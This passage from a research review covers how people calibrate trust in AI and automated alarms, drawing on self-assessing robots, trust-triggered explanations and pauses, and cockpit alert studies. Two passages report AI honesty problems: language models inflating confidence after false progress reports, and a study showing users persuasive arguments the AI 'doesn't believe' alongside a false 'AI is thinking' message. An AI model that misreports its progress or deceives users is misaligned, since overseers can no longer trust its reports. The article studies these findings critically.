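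which runs from −1 to 1. If eight of ten runs beat the target by 10 seconds and two miss it by 30 seconds, G is 8, L is 6 and the score is about 0.14. On a scale from 0 to 1, which Conlon and colleagues use, that is 0.57, and their labels would call it "fair confidence". The robot would nevertheless arrive on time in 80% of the runs. Israelsen and colleagues wanted a score that reflects the size of gains and losses because people care about both. A supervisor who reads it as a probability, however, would trust this robot too little.

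### Reporting again or only at the start

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) compared event-triggered assessment with a single assessment at the start. A simulated robot had to carry cargo across a grid to one of three destinations. Craters could disable it, and patches of dust made it harder to steer. The robot chose its destination at random, by its initial confidence, or by confidence that it updated after surprises. It made 100 attempts with each method in each of two environments.

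When the obstacles stayed in place, both ways of using confidence led to more deliveries than random choice, and they did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the robot made significantly more deliveries with updates than with either of the other methods (p < 0.001 for both).

The robot in this comparison acted on its own confidence, with no person involved. A supervisor would have to notice a report, believe it and respond in time. Only the robot with updates could change its destination on the way, so the benefit came from having both newer information and a chance to use it.

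In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. Many alerts only report trouble, but a supervisor who has taken over the driving also needs to know when the robot can handle it again. Reporting improved confidence could reduce under-reliance.

The later paper examined how sensitive the trigger should be. At a threshold of 0, the robot assessed itself only at the start, and at 1 it did so almost continuously. Across seven thresholds, a more sensitive trigger kept the reported confidence closer to a continuously updated figure but took more computing time. Comparing predictions with observations took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds. On a drive that should take a minute, a supervisor may have to act before the new report arrives.

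Conlon and colleagues use a trigger mainly to save computing time, while Pred-RC withholds cues to spare people's attention. If simulations became fast enough to run continuously, the robot could keep its confidence figure current without a trigger, and a designer would need a different reason to report it only occasionally. The accuracy measure is also limited because it compares the robot's triggered assessments with its continuous ones, and both could be wrong about how the task will end.

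The researchers then tried the trigger on a real wheeled robot. The table shows the average match between prediction and observation over 20 runs per condition, where 1 is a perfect match. The rough ground was a noisy zone in the simulation and a row of sandbags in the laboratory.

| What the robot met | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground it knew about | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground it didn't know about | 0.16 | 0.60 |
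| A blocked path it didn't know about | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order was the same in both settings, but the real robot's unexpected difficulties stood out less. A threshold chosen in simulation might therefore miss milder problems in the field.

A trigger also doesn't identify what has gone wrong. If the robot can't recognise the rough ground that slows it down, it may simulate the rest of the route on the same faulty map and report high confidence again. Conlon and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on the quality of the simulation and on the robot's ability to update it, and suggest that the supervisor could help supply information the robot lacks.

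Conlon supervised the robot in ten demonstrations, with the threshold at 0.05. When a cardboard box blocked its path, the robot stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence". After Conlon steered it around the box and handed back control, it reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about trust calibration, because Conlon had helped design the system and a stationary robot in front of a box is an obvious sign of trouble. A panel that was visible throughout also displayed the robot's confidence and updated it after a surprise.

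### How people respond to a machine's self-assessment

Some evidence suggests that people act on robots' confidence reports, but it concerns reports given before the task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people left more of the driving to a robot when it rated its prospects as good or very good than when it rated them as bad or very bad, though they still sometimes used automatic control after a poor rating. A project page by Conlon, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, describes a study of 155 people in which such reports improved performance in a simulated navigation task. A second project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a study of 21 people with a live robot that also updated its reports during the mission,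 but the page gives no results.

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen engineers and scientists in two rounds of eight. Each participant worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed assistance, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence.

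One classifier estimated its confidence from the probability that its network gave to the chosen label, which is often high even for wrong labels. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was right. The table gives the averages from the first round, assuming that each classifier got exactly 40 of the 50 images right.

| | Second network | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
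| Right labels that people replaced (of 40) | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Wrong labels that people let through (of 10) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Final labels right | 95% | 90% |

Better self-assessment cut under-reliance from about 23% to 10% and over-reliance from about 48% to 24%. The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from less over-reliance. People rarely mislabelled a clear photograph of a ship or a dog, so replacing a correct AI label with their own mostly made extra work for them.

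Participants also reported 34% more trust in the classifier with the second network in the first round, and 52% more in the second round. This may have been reasonable, because that classifier better indicated when to step in. But both classifiers labelled equally accurately, so higher trust does not in itself mean better calibration. The sample was small, and all the participants had experience with AI.

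Both classifiers requested help, so the study shows the value of accurate confidence but not of event-triggered alerts. The classifier indicated on every image whether it needed help, so its message was closer to a continuous display with two settings than to an alert. The study also doesn't show whether predicting trust helped. In the second round, the system used a prediction of the participant's trust to time its requests, but Warmsley and colleagues did not test it alongside a version without that prediction.

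The rules for when to ask for help may also give fewer prompts to the people who most need them. In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below 50%, and this threshold dropped by five points each time a participant ignored a request. People who over-relied on the classifier would therefore get fewer requests. In the second round, a network decided when to ask by predicting whether the participant would help, which again favours asking those who are likely to comply. Pred-RC has the same tendency because it values a cue by the person's predicted response. Such rules avoid wasted interruptions, but they also reduce prompts to people who ignore cues and might have responded to a clearer message.

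All these methods also depend on the machine judging its own performance well, which recent AI models still have trouble doing. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) describes tests in which eight models reported their progress during physical tasks and forecast the final outcome. The models generally became more confident after reporting progress, even when the report was false, although false reports raised their confidence less than true ones. When the models revised a forecast while falsely reporting progress, their estimate of how much of the task they would complete rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while the accuracy of their forecasts fell by 27.3. An alert triggered by low confidence could miss such cases.

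## Explanations and pauses triggered by high or low trust

Okamura and Yamada's drone program inferred trust from people's choices, and Pred-RC predicted what people would choose. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people directly how much they trusted an AI, and changed the AI's behaviour when they reported very high or very low trust.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After that they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The rating determined how the AI behaved on the next problem.

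Laypeople answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. One version had accurate confidence figures and was right 71% of the time. The other, which only laypeople used, was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

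### Trust mattered even with confidence on the screen

The first experiment only recorded how people behaved at different levels of trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates cover only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

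The doctors saw the AI's confidence every time, and the figures were accurate. The simulation drew each answer independently, so once a doctor knew that the AI was 70% confident, its earlier successes and failures gave no further information about whether this diagnosis was right. Doctors could sensibly use the first few problems to check the figures, but after that a good or bad run should have made little difference. Evidently, doctors still relied on the AI too much or too little a good deal of the time, despite continuous transparency. The experiment had no comparison group without confidence figures, so it can't show how much the display helped.

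Across the three combinations of task and AI, the correlation between trust and the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations use averages at each trust level, which hide most of the variation between people. The researchers also pooled everyone's answers, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between trusting and suspicious people rather than changes in one person's trust.

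Other recent experiments found a much weaker link. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) found only a weak correlation between reported trust and reliance among 300 people who predicted which university students would graduate. *Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke et al., 2026) found the same among 149 people who judged patterns in abstract figures. In the second study, participants' reliance matched the reliability stated in the instructions. Trust ratings may therefore be of some use for predicting a group's next decision but of little use for predicting one person's.

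### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested two kinds of explanation, which the language model GPT-4o had written in advance. When trust was 4 or lower, a supporting explanation gave reasons for the AI's answer. When trust was 9 or 10, a counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For a child with a hoarse voice, the counter-explanation supported the AI's diagnosis of laryngitis but added that the site of the pain might suggest tonsillitis.

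Each experiment had three groups. One never saw explanations, one saw them on every problem, and one saw them only when the trigger condition held. The table compares the triggered group with the group that saw none, at the trust levels where the trigger applied. The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
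| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final answers | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The paper's headline figures, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, are the best results from two different experiments. Both apply only to problems where the person and the AI disagreed and trust was already very high or very low. The gain over a whole session would be smaller. Total inappropriate reliance is also an unusual measure because it is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so it can exceed 100%.

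Most of the improvements from supporting explanations and all of those from counter-explanations were statistically significant. But these results depend on pooling answers across people, some of whom contributed many more than others. When the researchers averaged by person and included only people with at least three relevant answers, the trends were similar, but most conditions had fewer than ten people left at the extreme trust levels.

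Random assignment also doesn't fully remove bias from these comparisons, because an explanation may change a person's trust and therefore whether they still count as a low-trust user later in the session. If supporting explanations restore trust in the people who are easiest to persuade, the remaining low-trust users will be harder to persuade, on average, than the low-trust users in the group without explanations.

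### The same explanations all the time

This is one of the few experiments to compare showing explanations on every problem with showing the same explanations only when triggered by high or low trust, and the constant explanations did worse. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy, and they increased under-reliance among laypeople using the well-calibrated AI when trust was low. Constant counter-explanations helped less than triggered ones, and they left high-trust users of the overconfident AI worse off than no explanation did.

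When trust was low, both groups saw the same kind of explanation, so the difference must come from what they had seen earlier. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them. They also suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always see them. Either reason would fit the earlier experiments, in which showing people explanations on every case led them to accept more advice without judging it any better.

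This favours triggered explanations, but the researchers report significance tests only against the group that saw no explanations, not against the group that always saw them. They also had no group that saw explanations at random moments. Triggered explanations might therefore have worked better only because they appeared less often, in which case the system would not need to estimate users' trust.

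In a further experiment, one group received supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. This combination gave the best accuracy and the least inappropriate reliance, both for doctors and laypeople with the well-calibrated AI. The two kinds of explanation did not seem to interfere with each other.

### Pauses

The researchers had made people wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, to encourage them to read the supporting explanations. The extra time alone might have helped, so the researchers also tested delays without any explanation, on the science questions only. When trust was 9 or 10, people saw the AI's answer and had to wait 10 seconds before they could respond. The delay reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy.

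When trust was 4 or lower, the delay came before the AI's answer, with a message that the AI was thinking, and had no clear benefit. A pause seems to help people question an answer they were about to accept, but it gives them no new reason to accept one they distrust. The two delays also differed in timing, so the level of trust may not fully explain their different effects. Nobody tested a pause after the AI's answer for low-trust users, who might have used it to reconsider their own answers.

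The pause at high trust is a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people stop and think before they decide. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are long-standing examples in medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing functions to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

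Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which made them click to see the suggestion and explanation, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers pooled the forcing designs for their main analysis, and later found no significant differences among them. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. People with a forcing design found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw the suggestion immediately.

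Yet across all questions, people with the forcing designs found the right ingredient 57% of the time, about the same as the 56% for people without them. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that success fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions it got right. Forcing probably made people more reluctant to accept advice in general, which changes their criterion rather than their sensitivity. That would explain why a pause is worth adding when trust is high but may be useless or harmful otherwise.

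When the advice was wrong, people also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. Among them, it cut agreement with the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%, while the drop from 50% to 37% among the rest was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that designers should save the most effective forcing functions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A pause triggered by high trust is one way to do that.

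Making people answer first does not always work either. Half of Spillner and colleagues' 300 participants had to predict each student's outcome before seeing the AI's prediction, and in this task that increased over-reliance. Explanations raised trust only among the people who had answered first. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants in every condition answered first, so its explanations might work differently in ordinary use, where people usually see the AI's answer straight away.

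The content of the interruption matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Adding what-if questions about changing a step did not help further. Users nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing a design.

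### A real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the combined test of explanations with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small and now old language model, and two groups of 30 laypeople. The model answered each science question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. Its most frequent answer became its recommendation, and the share of attempts that gave that answer became its confidence. People saw the reasoning from an attempt that supported the recommendation when their trust was low, and from one that reached the other answer when their trust was high.

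| | No explanations | Triggered explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers right, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The improvements resemble those with the simulated AI. But if all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the reported confidence is 100% and there is no opposing argument to show, so people get no warning when they most need one.

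### Trust is hard to read from the record

All these triggers depended on people reporting their trust after every problem. Few users would put up with that at work, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. One of their formulas updates the estimate after each answer:

new estimate = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old estimate,

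where r sets how much the latest result counts. If r is 0.3 and the estimate starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.51 and a wrong one then drops it to about 0.06. Other versions weighted each result by the AI's confidence, counted its successes over the last five problems or compared its accuracy with the person's. The researchers also trained a linear regression on 45 sessions to predict how trust would change after each problem.

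They tested the estimates on 30 new sessions. The regression did best overall, and its estimates correlated with reported trust at 0.51. None of the methods was good at detecting moments of high or low trust. No method's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases that are caught, exceeded 0.5 for either. A detector scores 0.5 if, for example, half of its alerts are false alarms and it misses half of the real cases.

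One reason may be that several of the formulas use only the AI's results. Two people who see the same AI succeed and fail on the same problems get the same estimate, even if one began the session sceptical and the other enthusiastic. Adding people's choices, as the drone program did, would help to tell them apart, but according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, how strongly trust ratings relate to behaviour can vary widely.

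Some researchers infer trust from physical signals instead. Shamszare and Choudhury (2025), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, predicted trust in health recommendations from images of the face and the skin's electrical response, and did better when they combined the two. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) uses eye movements, heart activity and skin measurements, and acknowledges the well-known difficulty of making such models work across different people. Measuring trust this way would also raise a question of consent that a rating scale does not, even if the sensors worked well.

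### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking people about their trust might change their behavior by making them think about it. Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust with people who did not. Those who rated it were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. Their over-reliance was 34.8%, compared with 37.2%, and their under-reliance was 40.7%, compared with 42.0%. Schrills and colleagues designed an experiment to test the same question. They varied the timing and length of a trust questionnaire and found no effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how quickly they worked.

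Both results concern behaviour, and neither shows whether the thirtieth rating means the same as the first, because we can't know what it would have been without the first 29. People may repeat their last number out of habit, or lower it after each mistake because the question comes right after the mistake. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study that used a single rating, acknowledges that such ratings are also imprecise and reveal nothing about a person's reasons, but defends them as practical.

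Asking people to rate their trust could change their ratings more once they learn that some ratings trigger a pause. Someone who notices that a 9 brings a ten-second wait and an 8 does not has a good reason to report 8. Participants would have had little time to discover this in a session of 30 problems.

*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) describes a less intrusive method, which lets people rate their trust whenever they choose. The ratings can link a change in trust to the event that caused it. But the method would probably miss complacent users, who have no particular reason to report anything.

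### Acting on who is likelier to be right

High trust is a problem only if the AI isn't accurate enough to justify it. A trigger set at a trust rating of 9 out of 10 would fire even if the AI was right 99% of the time, and most of the counter-explanations would then be arguments against correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less undesirable when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

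Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, avoided measuring trust and estimated who was likelier to be right in each case, the person or the AI. Okamura and Yamada's method needed the same comparison but used group averages. Ma and colleagues made an estimate for each person. Participants first judged alone whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. A program turned their answers into if-then rules, which they could correct, and applied the rules to the ten most similar cases with known incomes. The person's estimated chance of being right was the average, over those ten cases, of

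w × (1 if the rules were right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5,

where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance), so that less similar cases count for less. A case at distance 2 has a weight of 0.5 and contributes 0.75 if the rules got it right and 0.25 if they got it wrong.

In a preliminary test with 30 people, these estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with people's actual accuracy. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%.

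The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups, who judged 20 more cases. The AI was right on 70% of them.

| Group | Final answers right | p, compared with AI confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | – |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Direct display: both chances of being right | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive workflow: person answers first if likelier to be right | 76.7% | 0.027 |
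| Adaptive recommendation: AI's answer hidden if person likelier to be right | 75.4% | 0.078 |

Showing people only the AI's confidence did not help them. They agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The other three methods reduced agreement with wrong advice compared with the confidence display, although the reduction for the direct display was not significant (p = 0.07). None of the three significantly changed agreement with correct advice. People without AI already gave the correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was right, so there was little under-reliance to correct.

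The direct display is continuous transparency, and the adaptive workflow acts on the same estimates without showing them. They differ by 0.9 percentage points, or about one extra right answer for every five or six people. On this evidence, taking the person's own chance of being right into account matters more than the choice between a display and a trigger. People may be unable to judge that chance themselves, because Ma and colleagues found in a small study that self-confidence was no guide to accuracy.

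Each method had drawbacks. Of the 59 people with the direct display, 14 doubted that a program could estimate their ability and 15 ignored the figures, while 19 followed whichever figure was higher. People found both the display and the adaptive workflow more complex than a simple confidence figure. Hiding the AI's answer seems to have led people to do without it, and they did worse than the confidence group when the AI was right but its confidence was low.

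### Whether this is honest

*Adjust for Trust* generated its explanations by prompting GPT-4o to make a persuasive case for each option "even if you don't believe" it was correct, and to raise doubts about each option on the same terms. A doctor who distrusted the AI therefore received a confident argument for its diagnosis even when that diagnosis was wrong. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that language models gave explanations of similar quality for opposite decisions, often in the same or similar words.

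A reasonable defence is that a good colleague also raises objections when someone agrees too quickly. The counter-explanations stated openly that the AI still favoured its answer, and every point in them could be true. Srinivasan and Thomason write that they want to recognise when trust hinders people's reasoning, not to force or manipulate them. They oppose misrepresenting the AI's beliefs and encourage designers to tell users that the system is modelling their trust.

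One of their own tests did not meet that standard. They showed a message that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no additional reasoning, to raise people's opinion of the answer. The message didn't raise their opinion, but it would have been deceptive if it had.

A subtler objection to the explanations concerns their trigger more than their content. A user who reads a list of doubts will naturally assume that this case is doubtful, but the list appeared because the user had given a high rating on the previous problem, and it would have appeared whether the AI was 55% or 95% confident. Users who knew this rule could allow for it, but they might then pay less attention to the doubts. The experiments did not test whether the explanations still work once people know why they are seeing them. A pause is easier to defend because it implies nothing about the case, and it also worked when trust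 was high.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive methods raise a similar concern. The methods are designed to use people's tendency to stick with the first answer they see, by showing the AI's answer first when the AI is more likely to be right. Ma and colleagues do not display the estimates behind this choice because the estimates are imperfect, and a physician who saw a flattering one might become overconfident. But a wrong estimate also does harm when it determines what the physician sees first, and a physician who never sees it has no chance to object.

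## Cockpit traffic alerts and the effect of false alarms

Like any other alarm, an alert about someone's trust can appear when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to appear when something is (a miss). Okamura and Yamada's drone experiments did not vary either error, but researchers have varied both in studies of cockpit and control room alarms.

### Traffic warnings for student pilots

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a target while a map in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft, with a new one every ten seconds. If an aircraft was going to pass within three miles, the pilot had to click on it to divert it. An automatic alert warned of these conflicts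 but was right only about 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, the alert produced ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold produced 16 false alarms and four misses. Every pilot used both spoken and coloured alerts, and both an on-off alert and a graded one that added a milder warning for borderline cases.

The extra false alarms did not significantly slow pilots' responses overall, as Wickens and Colcombe had expected they would, although responses took about a second longer when the cursor was easy to control. With more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89). Their error on the cursor task was also 11% lower, probably because they no longer had to keep checking the map for conflicts that the alert had missed.

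Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why d′ rose so much when the alert was only slightly better in the second experiment. Pilots who respond later see more of a conflict develop, which may account for some of the gain. The paper's abstract reports that pilots became less willing to act on alerts, but its analysis of the on-off alert found the opposite.

In the first experiment, spoken alerts helped pilots detect conflicts without worsening their cursor control. In the second, where alerts were more frequent, pilots controlled the cursor slightly worse with speech than with colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interruptions may therefore disrupt other tasks more as the alert threshold drops.

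These results favour a low threshold, but about half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a conflicting course, and about 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were correct. If only 1% of aircraft were in conflict, about 2% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their findings to such rare events, where false alarms could do much more harm.

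### Responding to alarms and relaxing without them

People who work with an alarm learn to respond when it sounds and to relax when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call the first habit compliance and the second reliance, a narrower use of "reliance" than usual. Meyer's earlier work suggested that false alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance. After false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. People who notice misses start checking for themselves, which leaves them less attention for other work.

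Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that the division is less clear. Their 32 students tracked a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's reading left the safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the other three had an alarm that was always right, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Students were told which kind of error to expect. The table gives averages for each group of about eight people. For the group without an alarm, the response time comes from comparable trials.

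| Alarm | False alarms | Misses | d′ for gauge failures | Seconds to respond after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

As Meyer's account predicts, misses did not slow people's responses to the alarms that sounded, but false alarms slowed them a great deal. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

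But false alarms also affected what students did while the alarm was silent. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Instead, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even before any alarm had sounded in that trial. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

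Another possible explanation is that students watched the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm, since this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues considered this, but pointed out that the students were slower to decide after an alarm, not faster.

### The meaning of silence

If a system has alerts but no display, users who know that it warns about over-reliance may take the absence of a warning as assurance that they can safely accept an answer. But the detector may have missed the problem or may not have enough evidence yet. Okamura and Yamada's detector, for example, could not respond to a first poor choice. A standing confidence display would give users something to check in the meantime.

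Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested whether people make better use of a threat detector's silence when they know how often that silence is right. Sixty people steered simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs interrupted the steering. An automatic detector raised an alert when it found a threat.

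Everyone used both a less reliable and a more reliable detector. The screen continuously showed figures on the detector's reliability, which differed between three groups. One group saw the detector's overall accuracy. Another saw how often it detected a threat when there was one, and how often it stayed silent when there was none. The last group saw how often its alerts were right and how often its silences were right. The table shows how often people accepted a silence without checking the photographs.

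| Figures shown | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% |
| Detection rates with and without a threat | 38% | 60% |
| How often alerts and silences were right | 84% | 91% |

When the detector gave no alert, there was no threat 92% of the time with the less reliable detector and 97% of the time with the more reliable one. People who knew these figures relied more on the absence of an alert than other participants did, and detected threats no less accurately. Knowing the figures made no significant difference to trust ratings or to how readily people accepted alerts.

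Du and colleagues take 92% and 97% as the ideal rates at which to accept silence. That is doubtful, because someone who can't tell which silences are wrong would do best to accept all of them or check all of them, depending on how serious a miss would be. Still, the experiment suggests that an alert would work better with a small, always-visible display of how often its silence is wrong.

### How often a trust alert would be right

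Du and colleagues also explain why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. They imagine an airport scanner that gives the right result for 95% of bags with a threat and 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of its alarms are right, because harmless bags are much more common.

The same arithmetic applies to alerts about trust. Suppose a user over-relies on an AI in 100 of 1,000 decisions. A detector catches 80 of these cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other 900 decisions, which adds 90 alerts. Only 80 of the 170 alerts, or 47%, are then correct. The detector gives no alert in the remaining 830 decisions, and this is correct almost 98% of the time, but the 20 cases it misses are a fifth of all the over-reliance.

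The next table shows how this invented detector's results change if over-reliance becomes rarer or the designer moves the threshold. The calculations are based on the assumptions that the detector's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 2.1) and that its evidence is normally distributed.

| Threshold | Over-reliance caught | False alarm rate | Alerts right if over-reliance occurs in 10% of decisions | In 5% | In 1% |
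|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 53% | 2% | 75% | 58% | 21% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 47% | 30% | 7% |
| Low | 95% | 32% | 25% | 14% | 3% |

A higher threshold makes alerts more believable but leaves almost half of the over-reliance undetected. Alerts also become less accurate as users learn to over-rely less. If the alerts halve over-reliance from 10% to 5% of decisions and the detector stays the same, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 30%.

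An alert that is usually wrong can still be worthwhile if it prevents serious mistakes. At the middle threshold, each correct alert comes with about 1.1 false alarms if over-reliance occurs in 10% of decisions, and about 12 if it occurs in 1%. A warning about a drug dose might justify that many interruptions, but a warning about the wording of an email would not.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms if the system checks often. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hidden hazards during driving. When false alarms were limited to 1% of the time windows checked, the system still produced 58 an hour, and at a 5% limit it produced 262. These hourly rates are very rough because they come from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. Designers of trust alerts would still do well to count interruptions per hour as well as per decision.

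### Graded alarms

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) points out that most warning systems turn a continuous estimate of danger into a yes or no, which forces the designer to choose a threshold. A graded alarm is silent most of the time, like an ordinary alert, but when it interrupts, it also reports how likely the danger is. It therefore keeps some of the information that a continuous display would show.

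*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared graded alarms with an on-off alarm in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students calculated orders while an automatic system checked 100 containers. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect themselves. Each of the three systems raised 68 alerts, about 43% of them correct.

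| System | Level of alert | Alerts right | Alerts that people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels of alert | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with the on-off alarm, and fewer still with three. The whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Graded alarms did not make people less likely to let a faulty container through, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

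The third level gave people little extra useful information. Based on the published percentages, someone who acted only on red alerts would have made about 17 mistakes with either graded system. Real users may have done better with three levels because it was easier to dismiss a warning that was right only 18% of the time. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people treated yellow warnings like no alert at all, in which case an on-off alarm with a higher threshold might have worked equally well.

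Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from graded alerts. In their first experiment, pilots controlled the cursor worse with graded alerts, mainly when the alerts were coloured. One difference from the chemical plant study is that the pilots could check the map to judge a conflict, while the students had only the alarm. Price's drug plan experiment also found little benefit from showing confidence when people could check the advice themselves.

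### How trust changes after an alarm

Graded alarms might also protect trust, since a mild warning that proves false is hardly an error. *Building better trust between humans and machines* (Robohub, 2016) describes this as the reasoning behind an experiment by Xi Jessie Yang and Julie Shah. Participants flew four simulated drones and searched photographs for threats, helped by a detector that gave either on-off or graded alarms. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) reports that the detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and that participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

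Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that greater transparency "may mitigate" the cry-wolf effect. They also found that trust stabilizes as people gain experience. They do not claim in the abstract that graded alarms made trust adjust faster or match the detector's reliability more closely. Neither follows from a weaker cry-wolf effect, because someone whose trust barely drops after a false alarm may be well calibrated or slow to learn.

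Trust can also settle at the wrong level. Guo and Yang model a person's trust as a / (a + b), where each success adds an amount s to a, and each failure adds an amount f to b. If the system's reliability is r, trust eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f).

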